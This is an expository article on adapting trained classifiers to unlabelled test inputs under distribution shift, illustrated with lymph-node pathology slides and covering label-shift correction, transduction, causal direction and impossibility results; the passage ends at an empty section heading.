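# Adapting a model to unlabelled test inputs: when it helps and when it harms

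## What does it mean to learn from test inputs?

Test-time adaptation techniques use the inputs a trained machine-learning model receives after deployment to change the model or its predictions. These inputs have no labels, because predicting the labels is the model's job, but they are plentiful and show what the new data look like. Researchers have tried to improve accuracy with unlabelled data since the 1960s. Research on adapting neural networks while they are in use grew rapidly from around 2020, and *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) reviewed more than 400 papers.

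Some programs look for breast cancer in lymph nodes. A laboratory slices and stains the tissue, a scanner digitises the slide, software cuts the scan into small patches, and a neural network marks each patch as tumour or not. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for testing models on data from new sources, includes a public version of this task called Camelyon17. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that Camelyon17's training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, and its main test set has 85,054 patches from ten slides at another hospital. Half the patches in each set are labelled as tumour. A developer might train a classifier on such data and then use it at a fourth hospital, which has a different make of scanner and a different mix of patients.

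Larger models have not solved this problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models of the kind that developers pretrain on large slide collections and reuse for many tasks. All ten represented the medical centre strongly, and when classifiers built on them confused one cancer type with another, the cause was often a resemblance between images from the same centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the researchers could predict a slide's hospital with 93–99% accuracy from nine of the ten models. A later comparison of 20 models found none that was fully robust. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an experiment with identical slides on different scanners. The models still ranked the cases about as well, but their calibration (the match between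 stated probabilities and real frequencies) varied with the scanner. These effects can make a fixed classifier less reliable, but they also show that the images carry information about where they come from, which adaptation needs.

### Risk and the two predictors

Let $x$ be a patch, $y$ its label, $h$ a predictor and $\ell$ the loss, which measures how bad a prediction is. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) summarises the standard account, in which the risk of $h$ is its expected loss over the distribution that generates the data. Nobody knows that distribution, so developers instead minimise the average loss on the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation.

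An environment $e$ is one source of data with its own joint distribution $P^e(X,Y)$ of inputs and labels. Here each hospital is an environment. The risk in that environment is

$$R^e(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^e}\,[\ell(h(X),Y)].$$

Two predictors matter for everything that follows, and Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, set them side by side. The pooled predictor has the lowest average risk over all the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ together, each weighted by its share of the data:

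$$h^{\dagger} = \arg\min_h \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} P(E=e)\,R^e(h).$$

The environment risk minimiser has the lowest risk in one particular environment:

$$h^{e} = \arg\min_h R^e(h).$$

The pooled predictor can differ widely from the environment risk minimisers. Suppose two training hospitals contribute equally to the data, and dull violet patches are equally common at both. At the first hospital 90% of these patches contain tumour, and at the second 30% do. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a predictor does best by reporting the true probability. The pooled predictor therefore reports 60% for every dull violet patch, while the two environment risk minimisers report 90% and 30%. Sixty per cent is the best prediction when the hospital is unknown, but a poor one for both hospitals. If every patch had the same probability of containing tumour at both hospitals, a sufficiently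 flexible pooled predictor would already be the best one for each.

The developer would like to use $h^e$ at the fourth hospital but has no labels to fit it. Many researchers have looked for a fixed rule that predicts well in unknown environments, for instance by discarding every feature that varies between hospitals. Gupta and colleagues concluded that, as of 2023, none of these proposals had convincingly beaten plain pooling on the standard benchmarks. They suggested giving the predictor the unlabelled inputs from the new environment as context.

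### How the new hospital can differ

Let $P_s$ be the distribution at the training hospitals (the source) and $P_t$ the distribution at the new one (the target).

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, $P_s(X)\neq P_t(X)$, but the distribution of labels given an input stays the same, $P_s(Y\mid X)=P_t(Y\mid X)$. Suppose the fourth hospital's patients are older and their lymph nodes contain more fat. Fatty patches become more common, but any given patch is as likely to contain tumour as before.

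Under label shift, the label frequencies change, $P_s(Y)\neq P_t(Y)$, but the appearance of each class stays the same, $P_s(X\mid Y)=P_t(X\mid Y)$. This happens if the fourth hospital screens mostly healthy people, so that only a tenth of its patches contain tumour instead of half.

Concept shift is a change in the probability of a label given the input, $P_s(Y\mid X)\neq P_t(Y\mid X)$. For example, the fourth hospital's pathologists might count tiny clusters of stray cancer cells as tumour when the earlier pathologists did not. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) give differing annotation policies and grading scales as typical causes, and see no clear remedy without explicit assumptions about how the labelling changed.

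These definitions overlap more than their names suggest. By Bayes' rule, label shift also changes the probability of a label given the input:

$$P_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P_s(y\mid x)\,\frac{P_t(y)}{P_s(y)}.$$

A patch that deserved a 90% probability of tumour when half of all patches contained tumour deserves only 50% when a tenth of them do. Label frequencies fully determine this correction, but no such formula exists for a change of annotation policy. Xiao and Snoek use "concept shift" more narrowly, for cases where the distribution of inputs stays the same. In those cases, no number of unlabelled slides could reveal that anything had changed.

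The new scanner is harder to classify. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) lists scanner differences both as a common cause of covariate shift and under conditional shift, where the appearance of each class changes. Castro and colleagues put scanner changes in a separate category, acquisition shift. They add a variable $Z$ for the patient's real anatomy and treat the image as an imperfect measurement of it, so a new device changes $P(X\mid Z)$ but not the anatomy itself. The separate category is useful because a scanner change can violate the defining condition of covariate shift. If a darker scan gives healthy tissue the colour that tumours had at the old hospitals, the same pixels no longer indicate the same diagnosis. Classifying a scanner change as covariate shift assumes that this does not happen. By Xiao and Snoek's count, the large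 majority of test-time adaptation methods target covariate shift.

### Predicting for the cases at hand

Developers usually build a classifier inductively, using labelled examples to derive a rule for every possible input and then applying it to new inputs. Transductive prediction uses the labelled examples and a particular set of test inputs to predict labels for those inputs only. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) describes this as "inference from particular to particular". An inductive classifier always gives the same patch the same answer, while a transductive one may change its answer depending on the other patches in the set. Pathologists do something similar when they notice that a whole tray of slides has come out dark and allow for it.

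The case for transduction goes back to Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, whose advice Xiao and Snoek quote: "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston (1999) explain why in *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions*. Estimating a function means estimating its value at every point where it is defined. With limited data, that is a much bigger task than estimating its values at the few points of interest, so estimating those values directly could be more accurate than learning a general rule first.

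Their experiments gave this some support. On handwritten digits from the post, with 317 training examples and 2,000 test examples, the transductive method had an error rate of 4.7%, against 5.5% for a support vector machine, a leading classifier of the time. On six other datasets, its advantage over the support vector machine ranged from 0 to 0.8 percentage points. The result on a regression task, predicting Boston house prices, was more telling. A larger set of test inputs lowered the transductive method's error but not that of the inductive method, which didn't use them.

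Gammerman and colleagues' transductive method did worse than an ordinary support vector machine at telling a handwritten 2 from a 7. It made five errors in 100 and left one case undecided, while the support vector machine made one error. This is not a clean test of Vapnik's advice, because the method handled one test input at a time and prioritized confidence in its predictions over accuracy. Still, predicting test labels directly, without first learning a general rule, evidently does not guarantee better predictions.

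A transductive method may win because it avoids the harder problem, or simply because it has more data, since it also uses the test inputs. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), the opening chapter of a textbook that Olivier Chapelle edited with Bernhard Schölkopf and Alexander Zien, finds ample evidence that the extra data helps but no experiment that isolates the effect of avoiding the harder problem. Vapnik's principle therefore seems to be good advice about what to aim for, while the gains seem to come from information in the test inputs. Many current methods are hybrids, which adjust a model on the test inputs and end up with a rule that could classify other patches too.

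### What each setting allows

Several research fields deal with changed data, and they differ mainly in what the developer may use and when. The table divides them as Xiao and Snoek do.

| Setting | Labelled source data | Unlabelled target data | When the model adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | During training | None | Never |
| Domain adaptation | During training, together with the target data | During training | Before deployment |
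| Source-free adaptation | During the original training only | The entire target set, after training | In a separate stage before prediction |
| Test-time adaptation | During the original training only | Inputs as they arrive | While predicting |

The second column may determine which kind of adaptation the fourth hospital can use. Domain adaptation requires the old hospitals' labelled slides and the new hospital's slides in one place, and privacy rules may forbid that. Source-free and test-time adaptation need only the source model, meaning the model as it stood at the end of training. The distinction between these two is partly a convention. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) counts source-free adaptation as a form of test-time adaptation, and points out that methods for streams can also run several times over a complete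 test set.

Researchers also disagree about what has to change. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines test-time learning as an update to some stored state (weights, running averages, a memory) that the deployed system then reuses. This definition excludes a network that only reads earlier inputs while its weights stay fixed, such as the predictor of Gupta and colleagues. But both approaches use unlabelled test inputs to change predictions, so both are test-time adaptation in the broad sense.

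Liang and colleagues also distinguish three protocols by how the test inputs arrive. The hospital may hand over a year's archive at once, so the method can go through the whole set many times before making any predictions. More often, slides come in day by day. The method then receives each batch once, must make its predictions, and carries what it has learned, including any mistakes, over to the next batch. In the most restrictive protocol, the method adapts to a single patch or one small batch, makes its predictions, and resets to the source model, so it accumulates neither errors nor knowledge of the hospital.

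The order in which test inputs arrive also matters. Patches from one slide tend to arrive together, so a batch may be almost entirely tumour even at a hospital where tumours are rare. A method that assumes each batch is representative of the hospital will then adapt to the wrong mix of patches.

### The puzzle

None of these protocols supplies labels. Unlabelled patches provide evidence about $P(X)$, but a classifier needs $P(Y\mid X)$. According to *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, unlabelled data help only if what one learns about $P(X)$ is informative about $P(Y\mid X)$. Otherwise the extra data do not improve accuracy and may lower it by misleading the model.

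Researchers have found that adapting a model to unlabelled test inputs can improve its predictions or make them worse. Gupta and colleagues report significant gains in new environments from unlabelled context alone. Niu and colleagues warn that entropy minimisation, which trains a model to make more confident predictions on its test inputs, can reinforce confident mistakes. It can also cause collapse, where the model gives one or a few answers to almost every input. They see these risks mainly when the test data differ greatly from the training data or the label frequencies have changed.

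The same procedure could help or harm at the fourth hospital. Suppose the classifier, trained on data that were half tumour, marks 80% of the new patches as tumour. Perhaps the new scanner produces darker images, which makes the classifier mark healthy tissue as tumour. An adjustment that brings the share back towards a half would then correct most of the errors. Or perhaps the hospital treats sicker patients and 80% is correct, in which case the same adjustment would turn many correct detections into missed cancers. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes more generally that techniques that work well against acquisition shift fail when the prevalence of disease has changed. Without labels, nobody at the hospital can check whether the adjustment has helped or harmed.

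## Why can inputs without labels say anything about the labels?

A developer with enough unlabelled patches to learn $P(X)$ perfectly could still know nothing about $P(Y\mid X)$, because any way of assigning labels is compatible with any distribution of inputs. Labelled data from the old hospitals help only if something connects those hospitals to the new one. So every adaptation method relies, explicitly or implicitly, on an assumption about how inputs relate to labels.

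### Clusters and sparse regions

One such assumption, the cluster assumption, is that points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. The textbook *Semi-Supervised Learning* gives an equivalent version, called low-density separation, in which the boundary between two classes should run through a region where data are sparse. A boundary through a dense region would split a cluster between two classes. For example, an image on the boundary between handwritten 0s and 1s would look like a very elongated zero, which people rarely write.

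Suppose a classifier uses only the darkness of a patch. At the old hospitals, healthy patches have an average darkness of 2 and tumour patches 6. The two classes are equally common, and the readings in each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is 4, which misclassifies 2.3% of patches. A new scanner then adds 1.5 to every reading, so the averages become 3.5 and 7.5, and with the old boundary the classifier marks 31% of healthy patches as tumour. The new readings have no labels, but they still form two humps with a gap around 5.5. Moving the boundary into the gap brings the error back to 2.3%.

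In self-training, the earliest method for using unlabelled data, the model labels the unlabelled points, retrains on its own labels and repeats. The method does not look for gaps explicitly, and according to the textbook, its result depends on the training criterion. If training only minimises the number of errors, the unlabelled points have no effect, because the model already predicts the labels it has just assigned to them. If training also favours a wide margin, meaning a large distance between the boundary and the nearest points, the boundary moves away from the unlabelled points. The preference for a wide margin therefore brings in the cluster assumption.

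A support vector machine is a classifier that maximises this margin on its labelled examples. The transductive support vector machine counts the test points too. Joachims (1999), in *Transductive Inference for Text Classification Using Support Vector Machines*, turned the idea into a working method for sorting documents, a task where labels are scarce and unlabelled text is plentiful. For a linear score $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and labels $y_i=\pm1$, one can write the objective as

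$$\min_{w,b}\;\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_{i}\max(0,\,1-y_if(x_i))+C^*\sum_{j}\max(0,\,1-|f(x_j)|).$$

The first term favours a wide margin. The second penalises labelled examples that lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. The third penalises test points that lie inside the margin, whichever side of the boundary they are on.

The third term makes the objective non-convex, so an optimiser can get stuck in a poor solution. The textbook describes a procedure that trains an ordinary support vector machine on the labelled data, uses it to label the test points, and retrains on everything. The procedure then repeats the last two steps while slowly raising $C^*$, the weight of the test points, so that unreliable early labels have little influence.

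Under stronger assumptions, unlabelled data can provide most of the information a learner needs. The textbook cites a 1995 theorem by Castelli and Cover about cases where $P(X)$ can be split into one distribution per class in only one way, as with a mixture of normal distributions. With unlimited unlabelled data, the learner can determine these distributions exactly and needs labels only to match them to classes. Its error then approaches the lowest possible error exponentially fast as the number of labelled examples grows.

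But the clusters may not correspond to the classes. If a hospital uses two batches of stain, the gap may separate the batches rather than the diagnoses. The nearest gap can also be the wrong one. If the scanner adds 4 to each reading instead of 1.5, the averages become 6 and 10, and the correct boundary moves to 8. But readings are half as dense at the old boundary of 4 as they are at 8, so a method that looks for sparse regions near its starting point would stay there and mark nearly every patch as tumour.

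According to Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, the vast majority of current methods use entropy minimisation, which assumes low-density separation, meaning that the boundary between classes runs through a gap in the inputs. They add that entropy minimisation works because a trained model's boundary is already roughly right, and that it would probably fail on a model with random weights. The shift must therefore be small enough to leave the old boundary close to the correct gap.

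### Whether the label causes the input

The cluster assumption doesn't explain why $P(X)$ should be related to $P(Y\mid X)$. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) proposed a causal explanation in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. They assume that the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect.

In some tasks, the input causes the label. One example is predicting how a cell will splice a stretch of genetic material from its sequence. Here $P(X)$ is the distribution of the cause and $P(Y\mid X)$ is the mechanism. By assumption, neither contains information about the other. Unlabelled sequences can improve the estimate of $P(X)$, but this does not improve the estimate of $P(Y\mid X)$.

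With handwritten digits, the label causes the input: someone intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image. Now the independent parts are $P(Y)$ and $P(X\mid Y)$, and both quantities of interest are built from them:

$$P(X)=\sum_y P(X\mid y)\,P(y),\qquad P(y\mid X)=\frac{P(X\mid y)\,P(y)}{P(X)}.$$

Because $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ share these components, evidence about the first can also be evidence about the second. In the darkness example, the positions of the humps come from $P(X\mid Y)$ and their sizes from $P(Y)$, and together these determine the best boundary. Schölkopf and colleagues call this setting anticausal prediction. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) cites a formal version of the argument, which shows that if a particular measure of dependence between the input distribution and the conditional is zero in the causal direction, it is strictly positive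 in the anticausal one.

To test the idea, Schölkopf and colleagues sorted datasets from three published studies by causal direction and compared the reported benefit of unlabelled data. In one study of 31 regression datasets, unlabelled data lowered the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156, the lowest value possible in a two-sided test of this kind with seven datasets) but usually brought little improvement on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). In a second study, self-training did not significantly help on three causal classification datasets but helped on several others. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) reports the same pattern for language tasks, based on a decipherment experiment and a meta-study of earlier work.

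The evidence supports the prediction but is fairly limited. The researchers sorted the datasets by their own judgement, and few were clearly causal. The third study had only one causal dataset among eight. Its methods that used unlabelled data were also not extensions of the methods they were compared with, so the unlabelled data may not explain the differences.

The argument assumes that no hidden factor influences both input and label. It shows that $P(X)$ contains relevant information in anticausal tasks, but a given method may not extract it. New inputs can also still be useful in causal tasks. Schölkopf and colleagues note that a simple model fitted to limited data may be accurate only where the old inputs were common, so it may need to change when the input distribution changes, even if the true $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same.

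Many tasks also mix the two directions. A doctor might predict a disease from its risk factors, which are causes, and its symptoms, which are effects. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) shows that the useful information in such tasks is in the distribution of the effects given the causes. Unlabelled records would help by showing how symptoms vary among people with the same risk factors, but not by showing how common the risk factors are. The causal direction is ambiguous even for the tumour patches. A tumour causes the appearance of the tissue, but if the label is a pathologist's reading of the image, the image causes the label. Treating the task as anticausal then assumes that the pathologist's readings closely follow the disease.

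### Recovering the new label frequencies

If the label causes the input, label shift is a natural assumption, since a disease can become more common without looking any different. Under label shift, enough unlabelled inputs can determine the new label frequencies exactly.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces the problem with a pneumonia classifier. For several months, the classifier marks about 0.1% of chest X-rays as pneumonia, in line with the true rate, and then it marks 5% in one week in January. The true rate that week would be about 10%, not 5%, if the classifier detected half of all cases and almost never raised a false alarm.

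The general calculation starts from the classifier's answer $\hat y$, which depends only on the input. Since $P(X\mid Y)$ has not changed, the classifier gives each answer as often within each class as it did before:

$$P_t(\hat y\mid y)=P_s(\hat y\mid y).$$

The developer can measure the right-hand side on labelled source data that the classifier was not trained on. By the law of total probability,

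$$P_t(\hat y)=\sum_y P_s(\hat y\mid y)\,P_t(y).$$

The left-hand side is the share of target inputs that receive each answer, and counting gives it without any labels. The only unknowns are the new label frequencies $P_t(y)$. With $k$ classes there are $k$ equations and $k$ unknowns. If $C$ is the confusion matrix, whose entries are the probabilities $P_s(\hat y\mid y)$, and $\mu$ is the vector of answer shares, the solution is $C^{-1}\mu$. For two classes this becomes

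$$P_t(y=1)=\frac{P_t(\hat y=1)-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}},$$

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate.

Suppose a classifier was trained on data in which 20% of patches contained tumour, and it has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2. At the new hospital, it marks 55% of patches as tumour. The estimated fraction of patches there that contain tumour is $(0.55-0.2)/(0.9-0.2)=0.5$.

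Bayes' rule then corrects each prediction. The prior odds of tumour were 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4, and are now 1 to 1, so the classifier's odds for every patch should be multiplied by 4. A patch with a predicted probability of 0.30 has odds of $0.30/0.70\approx0.43$, which become about 1.71 after correction, a probability of about 0.63. If the hospital flags every patch above 50%, the correction changes this patch from healthy to tumour, along with every other patch that the source model rated between 20% and 50%.

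The method works only if every class at the new hospital occurs in the training data and the confusion matrix is invertible, which for two classes means that TPR and FPR differ. The classifier can otherwise be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated. But a weak classifier makes the estimate less precise, because errors in the measured share of positive answers are divided by TPR − FPR. With 1,000 target patches, the standard error of that share is about 1.6 percentage points. The resulting error in the estimated frequency is about 2 points if TPR − FPR is 0.7, and about 16 points if it is 0.1. For any number of classes, the error bound of Lipton and colleagues also grows as the confusion matrix gets closer to being non-invertible.

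Epidemiologists used a form of this estimator in the 1960s, and it was standard by the time Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed an alternative. Their method uses the predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. It is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting a model when some variables are unobserved. It starts from the old label frequencies and alternates two steps:

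$$P^{(s)}(y\mid x_k)\;\propto\;P_s(y\mid x_k)\,\frac{P^{(s)}(y)}{P_s(y)},\qquad P^{(s+1)}(y)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N P^{(s)}(y\mid x_k).$$

The first step corrects all $N$ predictions using the current estimate of the frequencies, and the second averages the corrected predictions to get a new estimate. Each round raises the likelihood of the observed inputs until it reaches a maximum, possibly a local one.

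The same classifier illustrates this. In the old data, 53% of the patches it marked as tumour contained tumour, as did 3% of those it marked as healthy. If it predicts these probabilities and marks 55% of the new patches as tumour, its average prediction is 30%, already above the old frequency of 20%. Correcting the predictions for a frequency of 30% raises their average to 39%, and the next two rounds raise it to 44% and 47%. The estimates converge to 50%, which matches the estimate from the confusion matrix.

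The two methods can differ when the probabilities are finer-grained. EM uses more of the classifier's output, but it treats the predicted probabilities as if they were true, so miscalibration can bias it. Saerens and colleagues compared the methods on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on balanced data and tested them on data where one class made up 20% of cases.

| Dataset | Frequency estimated by EM | Frequency estimated by confusion matrix | Accuracy before correction | After EM | After confusion matrix | With true frequencies |
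|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 79.1% |

Both corrections raised accuracy by between 7 and 9 percentage points on two of the datasets and by less than one on the third, where the classifier was already accurate. Imperfect frequency estimates were enough to achieve most of the possible gain. On artificial data whose label frequencies had not changed, EM lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend testing statistically for a change in frequencies before making any correction, and Lipton and colleagues give similar advice.

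These experiments show that the corrections work when label shift is real. The shift was created by removing cases from one class, so the assumption was sure to hold, which it is not in a real hospital. The classifier from the fourth hospital, for example, was trained on data that were half tumour and marked 80% of the new patches as tumour. If its rates are again 0.9 and 0.2, the confusion-matrix method estimates a tumour frequency of 86% and multiplies all the odds by 6. This is right if tumour really is more common among the new patients, but if the new scanner makes healthy tissue look like tumour, the correction adds to the false alarms.

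The inputs can sometimes expose this mistake. Under label shift, the new inputs must be a mixture of the old classes in new proportions. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the source data to match the estimated class frequencies and checking whether the result resembles the target data. A clear mismatch rules out label shift, but a match does not prove it, because another kind of change could produce the same inputs.

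### When no method can succeed

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that assuming covariate shift, where $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same, guarantees very little by itself. This is true even though the developer then has labelled examples of the same relation that holds at the new hospital.

In their simplest example, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the classifier picks a threshold. The source inputs are odd thousandths (0.001, 0.003 and so on), all labelled 0, and the target inputs are even thousandths, all labelled 1. No input occurs in both sets, so a single labelling rule fits them both and covariate shift holds. The two sets also look almost identical, since every interval contains nearly the same share of each. Yet a classifier that fits the source data perfectly is wrong on nearly every target input.

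No method can avoid this. Suppose the even thousandths either all have the label 1 or all have the label 0. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs are the same in both cases, so a learning algorithm produces the same classifier. Each of its predictions is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

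Ben-David and colleagues extend the argument to two conditions that researchers often combine with covariate shift. The first is that the source and target inputs have similar distributions, as in the example. The second is that some classifier of the chosen type has low error on both source and target. Covariate shift plus only one of these conditions does not guarantee success, because for any algorithm and any sample sizes, some target labelling will produce an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half. The two conditions together are enough, even without covariate shift or training on the target inputs.

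Real labels do not alternate between neighbouring points, but ruling out such cases requires a further assumption, for example that similar images tend to have the same label. Covariate shift constrains labels only for inputs that occur in both datasets, and two image collections may have no images in common. Under stronger assumptions, unlabelled data can provably help. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) describes settings in which adaptation still requires very large samples, but most of the sample can be unlabelled target data.

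Ben-David and colleagues also give two tasks for which reweighting, a standard adaptation method, produces the same classifier. Reweighting gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target inputs. In both tasks, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label 1 below 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The classifier must predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it, and the best threshold for the source is 0.7. All the target inputs lie above 0.9, so the unadapted classifier predicts 0 for them and the reweighted one predicts 1. Reweighting therefore corrects every prediction if the target labels are 1, as in the first task, but makes every prediction wrong if they are 0, as in the second. The second task as described violates covariate shift, but interleaving source and target points, as with the thousandths, restores it.

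*When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) constructs a similar pair of possible worlds for the choice between keeping a model and adapting it. Translated to the hospital example, there are three kinds of patch, and each kind is equally common in both worlds, but the rates at which the kinds contain tumour differ between the worlds.

| | First kind | Second kind | Third kind |
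|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs, both worlds | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Probability of tumour, world A | 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.1875 |
| Probability of tumour, world B | 0.75 | 0.315 | 0.0625 |
| Answer of the kept model | tumour | healthy | healthy |
| Answer of the adapted model | healthy | tumour | healthy |

In world A, the kept model is wrong about the first kind of patch with probability 0.75, the second with probability 0.675 and the third with probability 0.1875. Its total error is

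$$0.45(0.75)+0.25(0.675)+0.30(0.1875)=0.5625.$$

The same calculation gives 0.25 for the adapted model. In world B, the error is 0.21 for the kept model and 0.5275 for the adapted model. Adapting therefore helps in A and harms in B.

No rule based on the inputs alone can choose correctly in both worlds. Such a rule may use any number of unlabelled patches and may include random choices. It keeps the model with some probability $\kappa$, which is the same in both worlds because the patches have the same distribution in both. The rule is wrong with probability $\kappa$ in world A and $1-\kappa$ in world B. These add up to 1, so the rule is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds.

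The cost follows directly. A wrong choice adds 0.3125 to the error in world A and 0.3175 in world B. If the two worlds are equally likely, the expected extra error is

$$\tfrac12\left[0.3125\,\kappa+0.3175\,(1-\kappa)\right]\;\ge\;0.15625.$$

So even the best rule makes, on average, almost 16 more errors per 100 patches than someone who knew which world it was. Letting the rule choose from other classifiers would not help. Averaged over the two worlds, the probability of tumour is 0.5 for the first kind of patch, 0.495 for the second and 0.125 for the third. With these probabilities, no classifier can have an average error below 0.38625. Knowing the world would lower this minimum to 0.23, so the difference is again 0.15625.

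In practice, two worlds will rarely produce exactly the same inputs. Jhawar and Wang also cover evidence that differs slightly between the worlds. They measure the difference by the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two worlds give to the same event. If the worlds are equally likely, every rule for choosing between them is wrong with a probability of at least $(1-\text{TV})/2$, which is 40% when TV is 0.2. A larger independent sample makes the worlds easier to tell apart, unless their input distributions are identical.

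Their positive result is that unlabelled evidence determines the right choice exactly when all the worlds compatible with it share at least one best choice. The developer therefore needs only enough knowledge to exclude the worlds where a different choice is best, not the new $P(Y\mid X)$ itself. Here, assuming label shift would exclude at least one world. In world A, half of all tumour patches are of the second kind, while in world B only 18% are. Since label shift keeps the appearance of each class fixed, at most one of these worlds can be related to the old hospitals by label shift. A developer with good reason to assume label shift could find which to exclude by comparing both worlds with the labelled source data. But if the assumption is false, the developer will still make the same choice from the same inputs, and that choice may be wrong.

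## When do an environment's inputs reveal its best predictor?

Jhawar and Wang's two worlds have the same inputs but different best classifiers, so unlabelled data cannot determine which classifier to use. In real environments, the inputs may be more informative. If hospitals whose slides look alike also have the same relation between patches and diagnoses, the slides alone determine the best predictor for a hospital. A developer with labelled data from enough hospitals could then learn how the best predictor depends on the slides.

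In 2011, Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott turned this idea into a method now known as marginal transfer learning. Their motivating problem came from flow cytometry, a test that measures several properties of each cell in a blood sample. Before diagnosing leukaemia, a pathologist has to separate the lymphocytes from the other cells by drawing boundaries on scatter plots. The clusters of cells lie in different places for different patients, so no fixed boundary works for everyone. But the pathologist can see where a new patient's clusters are and draw the boundaries without any labels. Each patient is an environment, and the pathologist in effect applies a rule that turns a set of unlabelled inputs into a classifier.

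### Marginal transfer learning

An ordinary classifier is a function $h(x)$ of one input. Marginal transfer learning fits a function $f(P_X,x)$ that also depends on the environment's input distribution, $P_X$. Nobody knows $P_X$ exactly, so the developer uses a sample of inputs in its place. *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* (2023) writes the fitted function as a map that takes an unlabelled sample and returns a predictor.

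Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, fit $f$ with kernels, which are functions that measure similarity. The similarity between two examples is the similarity of their environments times the similarity of the inputs themselves:

$$\bar k\big((P_1,x_1),(P_2,x_2)\big)=k_P(P_1,P_2)\,k_X(x_1,x_2).$$

For two classes with labels $\pm1$, the prediction for an input $x$ in a new environment $T$ is the sign of

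$$f(\hat P^T,x)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,y_{ij}\,k_P(\hat P^{(i)},\hat P^T)\,k_X(x_{ij},x),\qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th training input from environment $i$ and training sets the weights $\alpha_{ij}$. In effect, each training patch votes for its own label. Its vote counts for more if it resembles the new patch and if its hospital resembles the new hospital. Setting $k_P$ to 1 everywhere removes the influence of the hospital, which gives ordinary pooling. If $k_P$ is 1 within a hospital and 0 between hospitals, the method trains a separate classifier for each hospital, and no vote counts at a new one.

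Blanchard and colleagues prove that the best possible $f$ matches the environment risk minimiser in almost every environment if there is one fixed rule $F$ such that

$$P(Y\mid X)=F(P_X).$$

This holds because the rule $F$ maps $P_X$ to $P(Y\mid X)$, and these two distributions determine the joint distribution and therefore the best predictor. Both may differ between environments, so the condition allows much more than covariate shift, but it excludes pairs like Jhawar and Wang's worlds.

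Their artificial example satisfies the condition perfectly. In each environment, the inputs lie evenly over an ellipse, and the label depends on which side of the long axis a point falls. The ellipses share a centre but point in different directions, within a 90-degree range. Unlabelled points reveal the direction and therefore the boundary, whereas a pooled classifier did no better than guessing, however much data it had. The range has to be limited because an ellipse turned by 180 degrees looks the same, so if the labels turned with it, the same inputs could have opposite labels.

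The example also shows that a summary of the inputs must preserve more than their average. Every environment has the same average input, so the average alone gives no information about the direction. Blanchard and colleagues represent each distribution by a kernel mean embedding, which averages a function of each input instead of the inputs themselves. With a suitable kernel, no two distributions have the same embedding.

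Their analysis treats environments as random draws from a larger population. It bounds the gap between the average training loss and the expected loss in new environments by the sum of two main terms. With Gaussian kernels, $N$ environments and $n$ examples from each, the first term is proportional to roughly $\sqrt{\log N/n}$ and the second to $1/\sqrt N$. For Camelyon17, with three training hospitals and about 100,000 patches from each, these factors are about 0.003 and 0.58. They are not error rates, because each is multiplied by its own constant. More patches would reduce only the first factor, and halving the second would take twelve hospitals.

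### In-Context Risk Minimization

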